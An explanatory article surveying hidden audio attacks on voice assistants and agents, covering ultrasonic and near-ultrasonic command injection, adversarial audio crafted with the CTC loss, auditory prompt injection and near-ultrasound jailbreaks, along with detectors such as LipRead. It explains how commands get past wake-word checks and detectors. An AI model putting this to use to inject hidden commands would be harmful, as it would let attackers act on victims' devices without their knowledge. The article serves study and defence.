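# Hidden audio attacks on voice assistants, and the case for testing agents without generating them

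## How a voice assistant turns sound into action

A voice assistant, such as Siri, Alexa or ChatGPT's voice mode, is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them. A voice agent is a voice assistant that can also call tools, for example to send an email, search the web or make a payment. Sound from people other than the owner can reach this software, and researchers have shown that such sound can carry a command that nobody nearby notices. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, to send commands to phones, smart speakers and a car. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary recordings so that commercial voice agents took actions their users had not asked for.

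A hidden audio attack has two parts. The first is delivery, when the hidden command enters the system. The second is downstream behaviour, which is what the agent does afterwards, including the tools it calls, the checks it makes and the data it reveals. A tester can create the attack audio and play it to the agent, or give the agent the same command as text. How much the text test misses depends on what happens between the microphone and the tool.

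### From microphone to tool call

Suppose someone in a kitchen says a wake phrase and then "email Maya that I'll be ten minutes late". The words reach the device as small changes in air pressure. Most phones and smart speakers have a micro-electro-mechanical systems (MEMS) microphone, in which a thin membrane flexes next to a fixed plate. The flexing changes the capacitance between the two, which produces a voltage that follows the sound. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of hearing. Zhang and colleagues showed that real microphones and amplifiers, which designers treat as linear, are slightly non-linear, meaning that they add frequencies of their own. This hardware can therefore turn a suitable ultrasonic signal back into speech before the filter removes the ultrasound.

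A converter then measures the voltage thousands of times a second and passes on a stream of numbers. Sampling can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate, so the common rate of 44,100 samples a second has a ceiling of about 22 kHz. Speech needs much less. Apple reports that its "Hey Siri" feature uses 16,000 samples a second, which puts the ceiling at 8 kHz.

The assistant checks most of this stream only for its wake word. On an iPhone, a small neural network runs continuously on a low-power chip. It takes in about a fifth of a second of sound at a time and estimates which of some twenty speech sounds is present. When a score for how well these estimates match the sequence of sounds in "Hey Siri" passes a threshold, the main processor wakes and checks the same sound with a larger network. Another network compares the voice with five phrases that the owner recorded at set-up.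 Even then, the full speech recogniser on Apple's server can cancel the activation, for instance if the words turn out to be "Hey Seriously". A later Apple account, from the time of iOS 17, describes an additional check that uses the whole utterance to estimate whether the speaker was addressing the device. Other products have used fewer checks. The Amazon Echo of 2017, for example, accepted "Alexa" from anyone who said it loudly and clearly.

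A threshold that is too strict makes the phone ignore an owner calling from across the room, while one that is too loose lets the television set it off. Apple's original design lowered the threshold for a few seconds after a near miss so that a second try would succeed. All these checks compare a sound with a stored or learned pattern. None of the checks Apple describes tests whether a person in the room could have heard the phrase, and hidden audio attacks depend on that omission.

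Once awake, the assistant passes the rest of the sound to its speech recogniser, the component that turns sound into text. Early recognisers used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of how one speech sound follows another. Current ones such as OpenAI's Whisper use a single neural network to convert sound to text, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, describes. In the kitchen example, the recogniser outputs the string "email Maya that I'll be ten minutes late" and usually nothing more, so the speaker's tone and any trace of how the sound was produced are lost. If an attacker had produced the same string with an ultrasonic loudspeaker in the garden, the next stage would receive the same input.

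In 2017, assistants handled that next stage by matching the text against a fixed set of commands and starting the corresponding app. In a voice agent, a language model instead receives the text along with the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. It produces either words to speak or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its inputs. Here, the request names the email tool and includes Maya's address and the message. The surrounding application, rather than the model, executes the request, and it can first check permissions or ask the user to confirm.

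### Models that skip the transcript

The design just described, in which a speech recogniser feeds a text model, is called a cascade or chained pipeline. According to *You Are the Trigger*, it remains widely adopted because it is modular and works with existing text models. An audio-language model skips transcription. An encoder turns the sound into a sequence of numerical vectors, which enter the language model where text would otherwise go. Chen and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Some models match each short stretch of sound to an entry in a fixed codebook, so the audio becomes a series of discrete tokens, much like the word fragments of text. Others map continuous sound features into the same space as the text, and a few combine the two methods.

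An audio-language model responds faster than a chained pipeline and has access to tone of voice, but it produces no transcript between sound and decision for developers to check. In a chained pipeline, a developer can store the transcript and run policy checks on it before the agent responds, as OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide points out. Developers could run a separate speech recogniser alongside an audio-language model, but its transcript might not match the words the model acted on. There is particular reason to expect a mismatch with adversarial audio, which is audio that an attacker has altered by optimisation to get a chosen result from a model. The attacker tuned the sound to one model, so it may not affect the other.

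Audio-language models may differ less from cascades internally than the diagrams suggest. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared audio-language models with cascades that used the same underlying language model, so that any disagreement would come from how they handled sound. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ultravox reached 0.93 against its matched cascade when sorting news stories by topic, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found transcript words in the intermediate layers, and performance depended on that text-like information. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade, with kappa between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks for which a transcript is enough.

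Some audio-language models seem to build a transcript internally, where developers can't easily read or filter it. We can learn little about attacks from this, because Billa tested the models on clean synthetic speech and speech in background noise. A model that agrees with a cascade on such speech could still differ from it on audio that someone has optimised to mislead the model. The models were also from the same generation as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones may behave differently.

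Some products now combine the two designs. OpenAI's GPT-Live, introduced in ChatGPT in July 2026, takes in and produces sound directly but passes harder work to another model in the background, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports. In the API version, the background model is a text model that can take over both reasoning and tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. A developer who runs the background model can therefore inspect the text it receives. But that text is the voice model's version of the request, so if a hidden instruction has already steered the voice model, the text may look like an ordinary request from the user. OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the developer's application, which makes the application a natural place to stop a bad tool call, whatever happened earlier.

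### What people can hear

Frequency is the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and listeners perceive it as pitch. People can hear frequencies from about 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz (20 kHz), though *The Audible Spectrum* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) puts the upper limit for an average adult nearer 15 to 17 kHz. CUNY's *The Mechanics of Hearing* puts the basic pitch of adult voices at 85 to 255 Hz and the range where hearing is most sensitive at 1,000 to 3,000 Hz, which contains much of the information in speech.

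Loudness is usually given in decibels (dB), a scale based on ratios. Merck Manuals' *Sound Levels* puts the faintest sound a person can hear at about 0 dB, a whisper at about 30 dB and normal conversation at about 60 dB. Every 20 dB multiplies the sound pressure by 10 and the intensity by 100, so conversation, at 30 dB above a whisper, is a thousand times as intense.

A sound that is easily audible in quiet can go unheard when another sound covers it, an effect called masking. In one textbook example, a listener can just hear a cat scratching a post at 10 dB in a quiet room, but the scratching must reach 26 dB to be heard once a vacuum cleaner is running. Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency, and it continues for about a tenth of a second after the louder sound stops. MP3 compression relies on masking to store the covered parts of a recording less precisely. An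 attacker can also use masking to hide added sound beneath the louder parts of a recording.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the sound one wants with the power of everything else:

$$\text{SNR (dB)} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise are equally strong, as when someone talks over chatter as loud as their own voice. People find speech hard to follow at that level, but in Billa's tests the accuracy of a Whisper-based cascade fell by only 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points. Research on hidden audio often uses the ratio to measure how faint an attacker's alteration is. The "signal" is then the carrier audio, the harmless speech, music or noise in which the attacker hides something, and the "noise" is the alteration. A high ratio means that the alteration is faint, but not necessarily inaudible, because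 the formula ignores masking. A faint hiss in a silent pause may stand out more than a stronger change under a drum beat.

### Three ways to hide a command

In ultrasonic injection, an attacker sends a command at frequencies people cannot hear. The attack exploits the first stage of the chain, the microphone and its amplifier. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes it as a direct attack on the microphone. The hardware turns the ultrasound into an ordinary speech signal, so the attack can succeed even when the recogniser and the language model have no flaw and correctly process a command that nobody in the room spoke.

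An attacker can also play a command that people hear but can't understand. A speech recogniser works from a compressed description of the sound, and quite different sounds can have nearly the same description. The attacker looks for a sound that the recogniser still turns into words but a person hears as garbled noise. This exploits the speech recogniser, or the small recogniser that detects the wake word. The drawback, according to Song and Mittal, is that the owner still hears something strange and may go and see what it is.

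An attacker can also hide the command by adding adversarial audio to ordinary-sounding carrier audio, so that a listener notices only the carrier. Kaspersky's *Voice assistants hear things we don't* describes how Berkeley researchers altered an excerpt from a Bach cello suite so that a recogniser transcribed it as "Speech can be embedded in music". The attack exploits the trained model, which is the speech recogniser in a cascade, or the audio-language model where there is no separate recogniser. With an audio-language model, the attacker can plant instructions that the model acts on while it processes audio for its user, which is called auditory prompt injection.

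The boundaries are not exact. *Light Commands* (2020) used a laser instead of sound to drive microphones, but it exploits the same stage as ultrasound attacks. Its survey of earlier work also lists skill squatting, which involves no hidden sound because the assistant misinterprets a command that the user spoke correctly.

### Terms for describing an attack

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and can compute how each small change to the sound would shift the output. It is black-box if the attacker can only send in audio, whether or not they can observe the output. Chen and colleagues assume white-box access because many companies publish their audio models or closely related ones. They prepared audio on their own machines, then used it against commercial agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft. A closed product may therefore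 be vulnerable to white-box methods if a related model can be downloaded. Ultrasonic injection needs no model parameters, though Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has bought and studied a device of the same type as the target.

An attack also depends on how the sound reaches the assistant. With file input, the model receives the attacker's audio as data, for instance when a user uploads a recording for transcription. Over the air, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up, along with the room's echoes and noise. Ultrasonic injection works only over the air, because an uploaded file never passes through the victim's microphone. An online meeting is an intermediate case, since the attacker's audio arrives digitally but in a live stream.

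Attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. (Papers often shorten it to ASR, which in this field also stands for automatic speech recognition.) The figure means little until one knows what counted as a success. An experiment may count a wake-up, a correct transcript or a completed action, and these are related:

$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{delivery}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{delivery})$$

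The last term is the chance that the agent acts on the command once it has arrived. Suppose a hidden command reaches the agent intact in 60 of 100 attempts and the agent carries it out in 30 of those 60. The attack's success rate is then 60% if measured by transcripts and 30% if measured by actions. A defence can lower either the chance that the command arrives intact or the chance that the agent then acts on it, and a test that skips the hidden signal measures only the latter.

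### Cloned voices, replays and open requests

Several other attacks on voice assistants use sound that people can hear and understand. One uses a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Cloning works against speaker recognition, which Apple distinguishes from speech recognition because it identifies who is speaking rather than what they said. If a phone wakes only for its owner's voice, an attacker might clone the owner saying the wake phrase and send the clone on ultrasound. The clone would pass the identity check, and the ultrasound would keep the owner from noticing. This combines a hidden attack with a cloning attack, and a defence against either would stop it.

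A replay uses a genuine recording of the owner. Kaspersky notes Google's warning that a recording or a decent impersonation can fool its voice matching. Replays are usually audible, but loud music may mask a quiet one for people in the room while the device still picks it up. Calling that adversarial audio would stretch the term, since nobody has optimised the sound, but the command is still hidden from the owner.

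Anyone listening can hear a malicious request that is spoken openly. In 2017, characters in the cartoon *South Park* told Alexa to add grotesque items to a shopping list and to set an alarm for 7 am, and Echo speakers in viewers' homes carried out the commands. The difficult case is a recording that nobody plays. A user may ask an agent to summarise an hour-long meeting without listening to it, and Chen and colleagues point to self-hosted agents that fetch audio from web pages and messages automatically. An attacker would not need ultrasound or optimisation to hide a plainly spoken sentence in the fortieth minute of such a recording. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the agent treats an instruction it finds in someone else's audio.

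## Commands carried on sound people cannot hear

Ultrasonic injection relies on the microphone and its amplifier to turn an inaudible command back into speech before the low-pass filter can remove it. The conversion leaves a trace in the recording that a defender can look for.

### How a microphone recovers the speech

Call the command's waveform m, scaled so that it stays between −1 and 1. The attacker takes a steady ultrasonic tone and makes its strength rise and fall with m, much as AM radio puts speech on a radio wave:

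$$s(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(\omega t)$$

Here ω sets the frequency of the tone. All of the signal's energy lies close to that frequency, so a person nearby hears nothing.

A perfectly linear microphone would produce A·s, a scaled copy of its input, and the filter would then remove all of it. Zhang and colleagues model a real microphone by adding a squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s + B\,s^2$$

Squaring matters because cos²(ωt) equals ½ + ½cos(2ωt), and the first half of that no longer oscillates at all. Substituting s gives

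$$B s^2 = \frac{B}{2}(1+m)^2 + \frac{B}{2}(1+m)^2\cos(2\omega t)$$

The filter removes A·s, which lies near the frequency of the tone, and the last term, which lies near twice that frequency. It leaves

$$\frac{B}{2}(1+m)^2 = \frac{B}{2} + B\,m + \frac{B}{2}\,m^2$$

The B/2 term is a constant voltage and makes no sound. B·m is the command. The last term, (B/2)·m², is a residue that would be missing if someone had spoken the words aloud, so it is useful to a defender.

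Suppose the command is just a 400 Hz tone with amplitude 0.5, so m = 0.5 cos(2π·400t). The recovered tone, B·m, has amplitude B/2. Squaring m gives 0.125 + 0.125 cos(2π·800t), so the residue is a constant B/16 plus an 800 Hz tone of amplitude B/16. The 800 Hz tone is one eighth as strong as the recovered 400 Hz tone, or about 18 dB weaker. For a tone of amplitude a, the ratio is a/4, so under this model the unwanted tone never exceeds a quarter of the wanted one.

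Real circuits distort sound in more ways than the squared term describes. When Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet, they found the expected tone at 800 Hz but also one at 1,200 Hz, which the squared term cannot produce. With some ultrasonic tones, the extra frequencies were stronger than the 400 Hz tone, and speech sent that way became unrecognisable. The researchers also compared recordings of the word "Hey" with the original, using a measure of how much two sounds differ in the features that speech recognisers use. A recording of the word played aloud scored 3.1, and one recovered from ultrasound scored 7.6. Recognisers can usually process anything below 8, so the ultrasonic copy was poor but just good enough.

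The squared term also limits the attacker's range. If the sound pressure at the microphone halves, the recovered command falls to a quarter. Sound spreading in the open loses half its pressure each time the distance doubles, so a command recovered from ultrasound fades twice as fast, in decibels, as a spoken one. Because the command is recovered in the microphone, software that shifts a recording up in frequency has no effect until a loudspeaker plays the result.

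### DolphinAttack

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues tested DolphinAttack on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. With laboratory equipment, they got Siri to start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to aeroplane mode through Google Now and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi. The table gives the greatest distances they reached on ten of the devices. They counted a command as successful only if the recogniser's text matched it word for word, so the distances show how far away a command could be sent and still be transcribed correctly.

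| Device | Command recognised | Wake phrase accepted |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone SE | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

The Apple devices all ran Siri, but the results ranged from success at nearly two metres to complete failure. Two iPhone SEs with the same specification gave similar results, which suggests that the microphone, amplifier and filter were the main cause of the differences. Software also played some part, since Chrome's voice search on the same iPhone SE recognised commands from only 16 cm.

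Background noise also weakened the attack. In simulated settings, an Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. "Hey Siri", being shorter, still worked 90% of the time with street noise. A portable version built around a phone worked from 2 cm away, or 27 cm with an extra amplifier. Those ranges would suit an attacker who brushes past a victim or hides a device on a desk, though the owner might notice the screen light up or the assistant reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first send commands to dim the screen and lower the volume.

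Voice matching gave only limited protection. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried the wake phrase in 89 others, of which Siri accepted 35. Once activated, Siri accepted commands in all 89 voices, because it checked the speaker's identity only on the wake phrase. The test used an iPhone 4s, so it is weak evidence about voice matching in current phones.

### Longer range, solid surfaces and the victim's own speaker

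More power would extend the range, but loudspeakers are non-linear too. At high enough power, an ultrasonic speaker produces an audible version of the command through the same squaring that occurs in the microphone. In 2017, Song and Mittal reported sending commands to an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres away. *Inaudible Voice Commands: The Long-Range Attack and Defense* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) states that their attack gained this range by becoming partly audible.

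Roy and colleagues avoided the trade-off by dividing the signal among an array of small speakers. A speaker that plays only the steady tone leaks nothing audible, and one that plays only a narrow slice of the voice leaks a faint low rumble instead of words. The slices combine at the microphone, whose non-linearity recovers the whole command. They measured the leakage at 5 to 10 dB below the threshold of hearing.

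Roy and colleagues sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to smartphones. On average, the wake word worked half the time at 24 feet (7.3 m), and the greatest distances were 27 feet for Siri and 30 feet for Samsung's assistant. Attacks succeeded across a large room and from outside a house with open windows, but failed once the doors and windows were closed. The researchers suspected that a stronger amplifier might change this, but left the question open. The 2018 results therefore only partly supported the worry that someone in a parked car could open a garage door, since the attack needed an open window.

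SurfingAttack, which Yan and colleagues published in 2020, sent ultrasound through solid material, so the attacker did not need a clear path through the air. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) list it as still requiring a special transducer and give no range for it. They also credit it with hiding the assistant's replies from the owner by using the first command to turn Google Assistant down to volume level 3. They report that the laser in *Light Commands* (2020) reached beyond 100 metres, but only with a clear line of sight to the microphone.

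NUIT removed the attacker's need for equipment. Ordinary loudspeakers produce little true ultrasound, but they can produce near-ultrasound, a band just below the upper limit of human hearing that most adults cannot hear. Xia and colleagues hid commands in that band in apps, web pages and videos, so that the victim's own speaker would play them to the victim's microphone. In one demonstration, a web page open on an iMac played an inaudible command to a nearby Android phone, which then opened a smart lock.

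Of the 17 devices tested, 16 accepted commands from a second device's speaker. Ten accepted them from their own speaker, which is harder because an assistant turns its speaker down soon after the wake phrase. The shortest delay before it did so was 0.77 seconds, and the command had to fit into that time. On most devices the owner would also have heard the assistant's reply. Only the three vulnerable iPhones let the attacker silence Siri without also silencing the attack.

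The range depended heavily on the speaker and also varied with the target device. Xia and colleagues recorded the distance at which at least 80% of attempts worked. For a Samsung television, it was 4.6 metres against one LG phone but 35 cm against an iPhone XR. An iPhone's speaker could reach most other devices only from within 10 cm. At a noise level typical of a café, assistants carried out commands sent from a second device 40% of the time. Compression could also stop the attack. MP3 discards much of the near-ultrasound, and attacks on Siri failed in that format, although they still worked in AAC. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young people can hear near-ultrasound, which is why Zhang and colleagues had avoided the band.

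### Sirens' Whisper and language models

These attacks all used short, familiar commands because the recovered speech was too distorted for much else. A voice agent built on a language model will accept long and unusual requests, so an attacker gains more from a clean signal. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a clean signal using ordinary loudspeakers and near-ultrasound. They measured how the path from speaker to microphone changes a sound, averaged the result over several devices and rooms, and altered the signal in advance so that the changes would largely cancel out.

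They tested jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. They played 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark as near-ultrasound and recorded them, usually on an iPhone 14 Pro one metre away. A cloud service transcribed the recordings for the text models. GPT-4o-mini then graded the answers on two scales from 0 to 1, one for whether the model complied and one for how specific and convincing its harmful answer was.

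In their abstract, Ling and colleagues give their best scores on any commercial model, which were 0.94 for compliance and 0.925 for content on GLM-4-Air. Grok-4 and DeepSeek both scored 0.78 for compliance and about 0.74 for content. Of two audio-language models, GLM-4-Voice scored 0.98 for compliance and Qwen-Omni-Turbo scored 0.58.

These scores reflect both how well the sound arrived and how readily the model complied. The sound arrived very well, with a word error rate between 2% and 4% in tests with recorded office, park, restaurant and street noise. Moving the speaker from one metre to four lowered Grok-4's compliance score only from 0.78 to 0.76. But when Ling and colleagues removed the wording they had wrapped around each request, the score dropped to 0.178, even though the hidden channel was unchanged. Most of the headline score therefore depends on persuasive wording, which someone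 could equally type.

It is also unclear what an attacker would gain from a hidden jailbreak, since the harmful answer goes to the victim's device. Hidden delivery seems more useful for a command such as forwarding an email. Ling and colleagues argue that their channel could carry such commands, and the low error rates make that plausible, but they tested only jailbreaks. The set-up they describe also leaves out the wake phrase, voice matching and tool permissions of a commercial assistant.

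Thirty-two people aged 21 to 63 took a listening test to check whether the signal was audible. Each heard two labelled samples, one with background sound alone and one with a hidden jailbreak added, and then had to say which of the two a third sample matched. Average accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 52.5% across five backgrounds, one of them quiet, and no result differed significantly from the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners also rated how alike the two samples sounded, and the average rating was at least 4.92 out of 5 for every background.

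This is good evidence that most adults would not notice, but weaker evidence that nobody would, because the study included no children or teenagers, who are the most likely to hear near-ultrasound. One or two listeners could also have heard the difference reliably while the average stayed near 50%.

### Defences in the microphone

Because the squaring happens before the low-pass filter, a hardware defence has to act before the filter too. Zhang and colleagues proposed microphones that do not respond to ultrasound. Most microphones in 2017 did. For existing microphones, they suggested a circuit ahead of the filter that would detect ultrasound carrying a voice, recover the command and subtract it from the signal. Ordinary speech would pass unchanged, since it has no matching copy in the ultrasound. Roy and colleagues noted that adding a second microphone for ultrasound would make detection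 easy. All of these defences need new hardware, so they cannot protect devices already in people's homes.

The iPhone 6 Plus barely responded to DolphinAttack in 2017, though apparently not by design. Xia and colleagues later traced this to its amplifier, which had low gain and stayed linear up to sound levels about 42 dB higher than the iPhone X's did.

The same amplifier made the phone worse at recognising quiet speech. Xia and colleagues played a softly spoken command to three iPhones lying on a desk. The iPhone X and XR recognised it every time from 50 cm, while the 6 Plus recognised it half the time from 10 cm and never from 20 cm. Lowering the gain is therefore a poor defence for a device people want to use from across a room. A microphone that rejected only ultrasound would not have this drawback.

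Devices with several microphones can also compare the signal's strength at each one. Air absorbs ultrasound much more strongly than speech, so an ultrasonic command should weaken noticeably even over the few centimetres between two microphones on a smart speaker. Roy and colleagues built a detector that used this weakening, then defeated it by aiming two ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite sides to even out the difference. EarArray, a defence published in 2021, also relies on the weakening. Xia and colleagues accept that defences using extra sensors can stop attacks like theirs, but point out that many devices lack those sensors.

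### Detecting the residue

Software can look for the traces that the squaring leaves in the recording. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten clips of "Hey Siri" and tested it on 14 more, seven genuine and seven recovered from ultrasound. It classified all 14 correctly. This is weak evidence, though, because a detector that caught only two thirds of attacks would still catch all seven about one time in 17.

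Roy and colleagues based their detector, LipRead, on the m² residue. In the worked example, squaring a steady tone produced an 800 Hz tone and a constant. Speech is never steady, so the "constant" becomes a slow signal that rises and falls with the loudness of the voice. This signal sits below about 50 Hz, where genuine speech has almost no energy. LipRead measures how much energy is there and whether it follows the loudness of the voice. It also checks whether the waveform's peaks are lopsided, because m² is never negative and pushes them in one direction.

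Across all the attacks they tried, Roy and colleagues report that 97% of LipRead's alarms were real attacks (precision) and that it caught 98% of attacks (recall). Some individual tests reached 99% on both. However, precision depends on how common attacks are, and their recordings contained seven hours of attacks and five hours of genuine commands. If the figures apply to that mix, LipRead would have flagged about 4% of genuine commands. At that rate, someone who gives an assistant 25 commands a day would lose about one a day, almost always because of a false alarm.

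An attacker who knows about LipRead can try to play a sound that cancels the residue, but the cancelling sound and the ultrasound reach the microphone by different paths, and the attacker would need to know both precisely. The attacker can also add low-frequency noise so that the residue no longer follows the voice, but this raises the energy in a band that should be nearly empty, which is suspicious. Roy and colleagues tested 4,000 altered attacks that still worked as commands, 500 of them with deliberately designed distortions. Energy and correlation alone left some attacks too close to genuine speech, so they added the check for lopsided peaks. With all three measures, added noise made little difference to the results.

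The derivation suggests that making m smaller is a simpler approach. Halving m makes the recovered command half as strong but the residue only a quarter as strong. This shortens the attack's range, which may not matter to an attacker close to the device. Roy and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof their defence would hold, and it covers only voice signals.

The residue has the form (B/2)·m² only when the attacker puts the voice on the ultrasound in the way shown earlier. Other methods leave different traces, and Xia and colleagues argue that their own signal evades the earlier software detectors. They propose a replacement that uses the near-ultrasound itself. If a recording contains both a command and the near-ultrasound that produced it, squaring the near-ultrasound should give something that closely resembles the command. The method made no mistakes on 300 recordings of a wake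 phrase, 100 spoken by a person and 200 from attacks. They ran it as a simulation on recordings because they could not install it on commercial assistants. With no false alarms in 100 genuine phrases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The method also needs the near-ultrasound to be present in the recording. Ling and colleagues checked three devices and found it only in recordings from a Redmi Note 12. The iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision microphone had filtered it out, but the recovered command still came through on both, so filtering removed the evidence the method needs without stopping the attack.

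LipRead might do better there, because the traces it uses are at the opposite end of the frequency spectrum. But Ling and colleagues shaped their signal to make the recovered speech as faithful as possible, which could also weaken those traces. Testing LipRead against Sirens' Whisper would help settle whether software detection still works on ordinary phones.

### What has reached products

There is little public evidence of fixes in commercial assistants. Zhang, Roy and Xia, each with colleagues, tested their detectors on recordings rather than in commercial assistants. Apple replaced the iPhone 6 Plus, the one product known to have resisted the attacks, with models that had more sensitive microphones. Xia and colleagues suspect that Apple changed the microphones because Siri worked so badly on the older phone.

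Ling and colleagues say they reported their findings to the affected companies before publication. Their results show that an iPhone 14 Pro's microphone still turned near-ultrasound into usable speech, so Apple had not removed the weakness from that phone's hardware. The results do not show whether Siri would have obeyed, because the recording went to another company's transcription service and so bypassed any check Apple might run on the sound after it leaves the microphone.

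## Audio altered so that a speech recogniser hears other words

Ultrasonic injection works even when the speech recogniser makes no mistakes. An attacker can instead exploit the recogniser's mistakes, using sound at ordinary frequencies. The attack needs no special speaker, and no speaker at all if the target accepts audio files, but the attacker has to keep listeners from noticing the command.

### Commands that people hear as noise

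In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues exploited the way speech recognisers compress audio. Recognisers at the time usually reduced each short slice of sound to a few numbers for its dominant frequencies. The researchers calculated these numbers for a spoken command and built new sound from them, which discarded much of what a listener relies on. They then adjusted the sound until they judged it unintelligible but Google's recogniser still accepted it. The attack was black-box, since it used only the recogniser's transcripts.

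The researchers played the garbled commands to two phones about three metres away in a conference room, with recorded background noise, and paid online workers to transcribe the same commands. The table shows how often the phones and the workers recognised each command.

| Command | Phones, clear speech | Phones, garbled | People, clear speech | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
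| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The garbled version of "Call 911" failed as a hidden command because people understood it better than the phones did. The researchers suggest this may be because the phrase is familiar to American listeners. Whatever the reason, attackers can't reliably judge whether other people will understand a garbled command by listening to it themselves.

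Carlini and colleagues' white-box attack hid the words far better. It targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser built on hidden Markov models. The researchers used Sphinx's parameters to construct audio containing the right sequence of speech sounds, each as short as possible. Sphinx can recognise speech sounds that are too short for people to understand. One command worked 82 times out of 100 when played from half a metre away in a quiet room. Workers made 377 attempts to transcribe such commands, and only one captured the meaning. When they placed a hidden command between two spoken sentences, only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it, so most apparently took it for noise.

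That command took 32 hours to make and was tuned to one loudspeaker. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues tried to make commands that didn't depend on a particular model, loudspeaker or microphone, but their commands still sounded like noise. Carlini and colleagues left open whether a working command could sound like music.

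### Searching for a small change

Attackers make adversarial audio by slightly changing a real recording. Let x be the original recording, or carrier audio, written as a list of samples, and δ the list of changes to those samples. The attacker wants the quietest δ for which the recogniser transcribes x + δ as a chosen phrase, t.

It is hard to search for δ using the transcript alone. Most small changes leave the transcript exactly as it was, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change helped. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, therefore used a score that changes smoothly:

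$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The first term, ‖δ‖², is the sum of the squared changes, so it penalises loud additions. The loss, ℓ, falls as the recogniser comes closer to producing t. The constant c weights the loss. If c is too small, the recogniser still produces the original words, and if it is too large, the change is louder than it needs to be. The condition on the right caps the peak level of δ relative to the peak of the recording. Carlini and Wagner lowered the cap, τ, each time they found a solution and stopped when they could find no more.

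An attacker with white-box access moves every sample slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then recalculates the directions and repeats. Developers train neural networks in much the same way, but they adjust the network's parameters instead of the sound.

The loss function is harder to design for speech than for images. An image classifier has one output for each label, so an attacker who wants the label "cat" can increase that output, but no speech recogniser has an output for every possible sentence. DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, divides each second of audio into 50 frames and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a blank. A decoding step then looks for the best phrase. It merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so many sequences of frames produce the same text. Three frames can spell "no" in five ways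 (with a dash for the blank): nno, noo, no–, n–o and –no.

The probability of a phrase is the sum over all such sequences:

$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} \prod_{i} y^{i}_{\pi_i}, \qquad \ell(x,t) = -\log \Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here π is one sequence that spells t, and the y term is the probability DeepSpeech gives to that sequence's character at frame i. Multiplying these terms along a sequence gives its probability, and adding the probabilities of all such sequences gives the probability of the phrase. The loss is zero when the recogniser gives t a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. This is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers also use to train such recognisers. With this loss, the attacker does not have to decide in advance which letter goes in which frame.

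A command also fails if the recogniser gets part of it wrong. If an attacker could force each character independently with 95% reliability, the recogniser would transcribe a 30-character command correctly only about 21% of the time. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character made the alteration to the audio about 0.1 dB louder. They also found that a single-step attack, which can be enough to fool an image classifier, could make a speech recogniser misspell words but not produce a chosen phrase.

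"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" describes altering 100 speech recordings so that the recogniser DeepSpeech would transcribe them as other phrases. Ten wrong phrases were chosen for each recording, and every attempt produced an exact match. On average the change peaked 31 dB below the recording, or at about one thirty-fifth of its peak amplitude. Making classical music transcribe as speech took a louder change, at −20 dB. A change below −45 dB was enough to make DeepSpeech output nothing, so it is easier to hide speech from a recogniser than to replace it.

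All of these attacks fed audio files directly to the recogniser, and the altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner called the changes nearly inaudible but reported no listening test. In a paper a year later, Carlini and other researchers conceded that people can easily hear them.

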